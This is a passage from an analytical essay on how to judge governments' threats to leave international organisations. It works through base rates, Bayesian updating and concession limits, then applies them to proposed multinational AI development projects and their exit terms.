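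Most organisations in the data are also easier to leave, and easier to run without the leaver, than a jointly built machine. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that a member's withdrawal does not, on average, make an organisation more likely to collapse. The exit of a founding member does raise the risk, but organisations that lose an economically powerful member tend to survive, often because they reform or the member returns. A fishing commission that loses a member has a smaller budget, whereas the ISS would lose the engines that keep it in orbit. The difficulty of separating such a machine should make a partner more reluctant to leave and the others more willing to make concessions to keep that partner. Both effects would reduce the share of threats that end in exit. A low rate among such projects could therefore partly reflect concessions, and would not show that the others could safely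 refuse them.

Past threats may also be a poor guide to current ones. In January 2026 Trump announced that the United States would leave 66 international bodies. Only six are formal organisations by the definition used in the data, but the United States had never left more than two such organisations in one year. In Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2026), von Borzyskowski and Vabulas say that most threats should not lead to exit "if past pattern holds".

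### Adding a sign to the base rate

Despite these problems, 10% is a reasonable starting point for a public threat when nothing else is known about it. The partners can then adjust that figure as they learn more about the specific threat. Suppose they find a sign of a real plan, such as finished hardware that only a replacement would need, and this sign is four times as common among partners who will leave as among those who are bluffing. The factor of four is invented, since nobody has measured it.

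In a hypothetical set of 1,000 threats, 100 are real plans and 900 are bluffs. If the sign appears in 40% of the real plans and 10% of the bluffs, it appears in 40 real plans and 90 bluffs. Of the 130 partners who show it, 40 will leave, or about 31%. Odds give the same result with less arithmetic. The odds of exit start at 1 to 9, and the sign is four times as likely in a real plan as in a bluff, so it raises the odds to 4 to 9, a chance of 4 in 13.

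So even when there is good evidence that a partner plans to leave, a bluff is still more likely, because bluffs were much more common to begin with. If the other partners look for the sign and don't find it, the chance of exit falls only to about 7%, because 60 of the 100 real plans to leave don't show it either.

The chance of exit after such a sign depends heavily on the starting rate. With Vabulas's figure from the interview, the sign raises the chance from 20% to 50%. With the highest rate the regional data allow, it raises the chance from 40% to 73%. Partners who argue about how to interpret a budget or a half-built module may mostly disagree about how often such threats are serious in general.

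A second sign of equal strength would raise the chance from 31% to 64% only if it were independent of the first, and signs of a replacement usually aren't independent of each other. A partner that has finished the hardware must also have paid for it, so finding the payments after seeing the hardware raises the chance very little. Formal notice would raise it more, because a partner can build a replacement for years without giving notice.

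### The most that a concession is worth

The others should concede no more than the loss they expect to avoid:

largest worthwhile concession = probability of exit × loss from exit

The others should concede at most the probability of an exit times what they would lose from it, which is the bargaining model's threshold in another form. If they would lose 200, they should concede up to 20 when the probability of an exit is 10%, and up to about 62 when it is 31%. A partner that badly wants to stay may settle for much less.

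The formula assumes that the concession removes the danger completely. If the chance of exit is still 15% afterwards, the concession has reduced the risk by only about 16 percentage points and is worth at most 32. Hardware and budgets make this a serious problem. They suggest that the partner may leave, which makes the others more anxious to concede, but they also suggest that it has a plan no concession will change.

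Hedging is useful in either case. Suppose the others could spend 30 on preparations that would cut their loss from 200 to 50 if the partner left. At a 31% chance of exit, their expected loss would fall from about 62 to 15, which is a saving of more than the 30 they spent. Hedging also gives the partner nothing for making the threat.

A concession can cost more than it seems to, because it may encourage other demands. Suppose the partner wants 40. Against an expected loss of 62, this looks like a good deal. But if giving way leads another member, or the same one at the next renewal, to demand another 40 and get it, the others will have paid 80 to avoid a loss of 62. In general, if each concession costs c and the first leads to k more, the others should give way only if

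c × (1 + k) < probability of exit × loss from exit

With these numbers, conceding stops being worthwhile once it leads to more than about half of a further concession on average.

The size of k in practice is uncertain. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas cite an argument from research on the European Union that accommodating a country that leaves makes leaving more attractive to the rest, but nobody has tested this across many organisations. After Britain voted to leave, popular support for integration rose in other member states, whose citizens had watched a long and difficult exit. Most exits don't prompt others, though there are exceptions such as the UN Industrial Development Organization, which eight countries left between 2012 and 2017 after Britain did. But this evidence is about countries copying an exit, and a threat that wins a concession is much easier to copy.

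Members can reduce this danger by giving each other a way to ask for changes without threatening to leave. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas recommend that organisations review members' grievances together at regular intervals instead of answering each demand as it arrives. A member with a fair complaint could then get a better deal at the next review, and the others would not have to decide whether it was bluffing.

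## Judging a member's threat to leave a joint AI project

In a joint AI project, several governments would split the cost of training an advanced AI model and share control over it. No group of governments appears to be doing this yet, so nobody has threatened to leave. Researchers have published detailed plans for such projects, but they include very little about how a member could leave.

### Proposals and their exit terms

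Many of the plans aim at artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks that people can do. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed creating the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Others have called for a "CERN for AI", but RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) found five different ideas behind that phrase and no consistent view of the body's purpose.

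*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, sets out a draft treaty in plain English. It proposes nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, and four countries that the chip industry depends on (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). The United States would have 52% of the votes and half of the computing power. Members would promise not to train any model with more than 10²⁷ computing operations unless the project approved, and the draft has no withdrawal clause.

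Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, quotes the rule in international law that a state cannot withdraw from a treaty that doesn't mention withdrawal unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. A state can also appeal to a fundamental change of circumstances, as British lawyers considered doing for Concorde. A member of Forethought's project might therefore have no legal right to leave, though that would hardly stop a country with half of the computers on its territory. The treaty would also be temporary. Members would have to agree on permanent terms within five years of AGI's arrival, or by 2045 if that came sooner, and any of them could then refuse to sign.

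Two other plans leave out both the United States and China. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that "bridge powers" jointly build frontier models, the most capable models of their time. Bridge powers are countries with some of the necessary talent, data and chips but too little to keep up alone. The plan cites CERN and ITER as precedents but does not discuss withdrawal. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, does worry about members leaving. He would start the coalition with the EU, Canada and Australia, and expects the United States to try to buy off members one at a time. He therefore thinks the coalition would need a binding way to commit most of its money, talent and infrastructure in advance.

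Some proposals for agreements to limit AI development include explicit exit terms. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would require a departing state to give 12 months' notice and help certify that it could not build dangerous AI afterwards. Finke recommends four months' notice.

Governments have so far agreed only to much looser arrangements. In November 2026 the United States and nine other countries signed the San Francisco Declaration, which aims to protect the technology and infrastructure behind AI and sets up working groups (Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains*, 2026). A group of 20 countries and the EU, which includes some of the same signatories, has called for controls on frontier models. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) describes that statement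 as "just a call to action". The EU's own "CERN for AI" is a plan for large data centres, and a European Commission spokeswoman said the reference to CERN was symbolic (Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe’s ‘CERN for AI’*). CERN itself is developing a model with the French company Mistral, but for particle physics (CNA's *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare*).

### What Intelsat's members got without an alternative

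Forethought based its treaty on Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to own and run a global system of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts that European governments first considered threatening to build a rival system. They realised their technology was not good enough and negotiated instead, as the outside option principle would predict.

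They still won some protection. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes but needed another 12.5% for important decisions, which it could not reach without some European support. It also promised to negotiate permanent terms later, when everyone expected its lead in satellites to be smaller. The permanent terms, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40% and included a procedure for setting up separate systems. By the 1980s, regional systems such as Europe's Eutelsat were competing with Intelsat.

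The Europeans had no alternative in 1964, so they secured a set date for new talks, when they might have one. Members of an AI project could also ask for a set date, but it would help them only if the leading country's advantage had shrunk by then. If AI systems sped up the leader's research, the other members could be in a weaker position at the second negotiation than at the first.

### What would count as an independent alternative

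A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and they determine how the model responds. They are stored in files, so a member that has a copy and enough chips can run the model without the project. To have an independent alternative to a joint AI project, a member would need:

- computing power that the other members cannot switch off
- model weights that it may keep and is able to run
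- staff who can operate, adapt and protect the model
- the chips, data, money and researchers to train a successor

A member with the first three can run a copied model, but it also needs the fourth to keep pace. Suppose a member leaves with a copy of the latest model, and the project finishes a better one every six months. Two years later, the member is four models behind. Its copy may still be good enough for translating documents, but not for defending a power grid against attackers who use the newest systems.

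Training a successor is also much more expensive than running a copy. Abecassis and colleagues project that the cost of a leading training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and the cost of its computers from $3 billion to more than $20 billion, though they warn that such figures are unreliable. A full programme needs many runs, and *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* gives his estimate of about $500 billion over four years, plus roughly $100 billion for every six months of delay.

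The first premise of the bluff argument, that the partner would be worse off outside, therefore depends on how far ahead the partner looks. A government that cares mostly about the next year could be better off leaving with a copy, even if its successors would regret it.

Joining could also destroy a member's alternative. Under Forethought's treaty, members would give up large training runs of their own, and after a few years their researchers would have moved to the project or found other work. The longer a member had belonged, the less believable its threat to leave would be, unless it had secretly kept a team together.

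### A state with its own frontier laboratory

A member that is home to the project's developers already has most of what it needs to run its own project on the day it joins. In Forethought's plan, this member would be the United States, whose companies could build the models under contract. If it left, the others might lose the developers and half of the computing power at once. The project would probably end or fall far behind.

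The argument that a partner with no alternative is bluffing doesn't apply to a member that has one. The usual tests for a real alternative don't help much either, because the member would pass most of them even if it meant to stay. Better signs that it plans to leave would be a large training run outside the project, a ban on foreign engineers entering its data centres, or a law allowing it to take over the project's computers. An unapproved training run would be especially strong evidence, because it would break the treaty and a member that wanted to stay would have little reason to risk that.

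The other members should assume that the member threatening to leave could do so, and ask what it would lack outside the project. Forethought points out in its history of Intelsat that the United States relies on the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and on ASML, a Dutch company that makes chipmaking machines. The United States can't replace either at present, but it could build up its own industry or acquire enough chips to reach AGI. A threat to leave that isn't credible in the project's first year could therefore become credible by the fifth.

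A member might also leave without making a threat. Forethought worries that the United States could seize the data centres once the project had created AGI. To prevent this, it suggests kill switches that the leaders of all founding members could use. It also suggests encrypting the weights, if technically feasible, and giving each founder a part, so that two-thirds of the founders would have to agree to unlock them.

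With nine founders, six would be needed to unlock the model. One departing member could not unlock it alone, and the remaining eight still could. But if four left and took their parts with them, the other five would be locked out unless the rules provided for this. The four chip-industry countries could do this together, even if none of them owned a frontier laboratory. The kill switches could be more dangerous. If each founder could use its switch alone, a member with no alternative to the project could stop it for everybody, and a quarrel might end in a shutdown that no government had wanted at the start.

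### A supplier of chips or chipmaking tools

A country like the Netherlands could be essential to a project without having a frontier laboratory. If it left, its best option would probably be someone else's project. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* argues that middle powers should be willing to stop sending chips to the United States and turn to China if the Americans do not give them enough access to AI. A supplier that did this would then depend on China, which would own the models and could also cut it off.

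A supplier's exit would hurt the project slowly. The chips already installed would still work, so the project could keep running its current model and perhaps train the next one. It would face a shortage when it needed a new generation of computers. The other members would have time to negotiate, but if the supplier had no competitor, they might not find a replacement for years.

A supplier country that really planned to leave would sign long-term contracts with a rival buyer, grant export licences for the deliveries and reserve production for them. A minister's statement that the country was reviewing its options would be weak evidence of such a plan, as would a visit to Beijing.

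If the supplier depended on American military protection, the other members could reasonably doubt its threat to side with China. Leicht thinks that Japan and South Korea would be unlikely to join even a coalition of democracies against American wishes, partly because they need security guarantees. The other members should take a threat to deliver late more seriously, because the supplier could slow the project down while remaining a member and keeping its access to the models.

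Suppliers would be stronger together because the United States would find it harder to work around several of them than one. A blogger, guywj, suggests in *The Future's Not Set* that middle powers pool their control over different parts of the AI supply chain to win access to frontier models, before they consider building their own. However, each supplier would be tempted to keep selling while the others boycotted, so the threat would be convincing only if they had bound themselves to act together.

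### A host of data centres

Some members might mainly offer land and electricity. Leicht mentions Australia, Canada and Norway as attractive hosts, and The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026) describes a five-gigawatt American and Emirati campus planned for Abu Dhabi. A host that left would keep the buildings, the power supply and perhaps the chips. It could run open models on the chips or rent them to another country, but it could not run the project's own model if the encryption worked.

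The others would lose computing power at once, but they would keep the model if they had copies elsewhere. If the host had a quarter of the chips, a three-month training run would take four months. According to figures Finke cites from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took around four months, and the fastest planned one of gigawatt size will take 12. The others could therefore replace many sites fairly quickly if they could get the chips.

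Signs of a real plan to leave would include a contract with a new tenant, local engineers who could run the site alone, and a source of replacement chips outside the other members' control. The chips matter most because, as Abecassis and colleagues note, access to enough computing power in practice means access to American processors. If a host could no longer buy them, its alternative to the joint project would be good at first but get worse each year.

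A host's threat to close its site for a few months would be easier to believe than a threat to leave permanently and continue alone. If the host kept chips that belonged to the project, that would be confiscation, and other customers might hesitate to use the host again. A host that threatens to leave most likely wants higher payments or a larger share of the computing time.

### A funder

A member that contributes only money could buy access to somebody else's models, use open ones or do without. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), no middle power can match American or Chinese AI alone. A middle-power funder would therefore have no independent alternative.

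The funder's exit would do less damage than another member's would, because it would not stop any machines. If the project cost $500 billion over four years and the funder had promised a tenth of that, the others would have to find $12.5 billion a year to replace it. To keep the funder in, they should concede no more than that loss multiplied by the chance that it would leave. The loss would be greater before construction began, when one withdrawal could persuade other parliaments not to pay.

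A funder that misses an instalment, or budgets no money for the next one, may be preparing to leave. A cut to its own AI research would be a further warning, as the American cuts to fusion research were before the United States left ITER.

Lacking an alternative is a weaker sign of bluffing for the funder than for the other three members, because leaving would save it money immediately, while the benefits it gave up might be years away. The others should take its threat most seriously after a change of government or shortly before a large payment is due.

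The project could also make a funder's exit less harmful. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes that companies develop AGI with shareholders from many countries. A funder could then leave by selling its shares to another investor, and the company would keep the money it had raised.

### Open models as a fallback

Developers of open models publish the weights, so anyone with suitable computers can download and run them. This gives every member an outside option that the ISS partners never had. It is safer in one respect than buying access to a closed model, because no government can shut down weights that a member has already copied onto its own machines. Before Leicht wrote his essay, the US government had used export controls to shut down Fable 5, then the leading model, for domestic reasons, which also cut off American allies. Some open-model licences do restrict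 use, however. Meta's Llama licence, for example, prohibits most military uses.

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. The 2025 *Blueprint* put the gap at three months for some capabilities and more than six months in general, so the figure depends on what is measured and when. These comparisons cover only models that developers have released. A joint project might keep its best model unreleased for months, and a member that left for an open model would then be further behind the project than the published gap suggests.

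Leaving can be worthwhile if open models lag only a little behind the project's model. Suppose the project's model is worth 100 a year to a member, an open model is worth 80, and membership costs 30. The member gets 70 by staying and 80 by leaving, so it would prefer to leave even though the open model is worse. If the open model were worth only 40, the member would be 30 better off staying.

Faster progress could change the value of the open model even if its lag in months stayed the same. For example, the length of the tasks that the best models can complete might go from doubling every four months to doubling every month.

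| Doubling time at the frontier | Lag of open models | Length of tasks an open model can complete, compared with the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | One half |
| 1 month | 4 months | One sixteenth |
| 1 month | 1 month | One half |

In the last row, the developers of open models have sped up as much as everyone else. Abecassis and colleagues expect the gap to widen, because the best AI systems would help their owners improve them further. They also expect security agencies to press developers not to publish the weights of dangerous models. Both arguments are plausible but uncertain, because developers of open models can also use AI in their research, and a country that is behind may want to publish its models to weaken the leader. A member that plans to rely on open models depends on somebody continuing to publish good ones.

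Open models also protect the members who stay. If a laboratory or a host left and the project collapsed, the remaining members could use the same open models as the one that left. They would therefore lose less from an exit and could concede less to prevent one.

Project Tapestry, which the AI Alliance announced in April 2026, would build this fallback into the project. Participants would help train an open base model and develop their own versions, which they would own and control. A participant that left would keep the base model and its own version, so it would lose little by leaving, and the others could not easily force concessions from it. The organisers are a nonprofit group, not governments.

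### How far the space station is a guide

The ISS is arguably a misleading comparison. A member of an AI project might leave with a copy of the weights while the others kept a working model, which Russia could not do with the station. The member could also make the copy in secret. Because a half-built space station is hard to hide, the absence of visible preparations was much more reassuring in Russia's case than it would be in an AI project.

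Alternatives can also appear much faster in AI. Russia has spent years planning its new station and has yet to launch the first module. A member of an AI project might get an alternative between two meetings if somebody publishes a strong open model or makes the member an offer. Leicht imagines the United States tempting Britain with data centres and an exemption from export controls. A finding that a member has no alternative could be out of date within months.

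A partner might also gain more by leaving a joint AI project than by leaving the ISS. The AI project might produce something that one partner could seize and use to dominate the rest, which the ISS never did. The temptation to do this would be strongest just as the project succeeded.

A member that copies the project's latest model still can't make the next one without data centres, chips, electricity and experienced researchers. These are scarce and expensive, and the larger items are hard to conceal. An alternative that appears overnight usually belongs to someone else, so the member would depend on that owner instead. The founders could also make copying harder by dividing the model's weights among themselves, as Forethought suggests.

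This reply is convincing about a member that wants to stay at the frontier. The ISS is a useful guide in that case, and the other partners can judge the threat by looking for money, hardware and staff, as they would with a space station. The reply is less convincing about a member that would be content with a copy for a year or two. That member could leave with hardly any preparation, so its failure to build anything would not show that it was bluffing.

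The ISS agreement's one year of notice is too short for the station, because NASA would need longer to replace what Russia does. In an AI project, though, a year might give the departing member time to see two new models and recruit the people who trained them. Another reason Finke prefers four months is that a member might need to leave quickly to avoid falling behind if a country outside his proposed agreement began to catch up. That agreement would limit AI, but a member of a slow joint project could face the same problem.

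The remaining members would need more notice for some departures than for others, since they might replace a data centre within a year, but not the only supplier of a chipmaking machine. A single notice period would suit neither side well. A treaty could instead end the departing member's access to new models soon after it gave notice, but require it to keep delivering chips or money for longer. The departing member would object that it was still contributing to a project whose new models it could no longer use, so the founders would have to agree on these terms before any of them wanted to leave.
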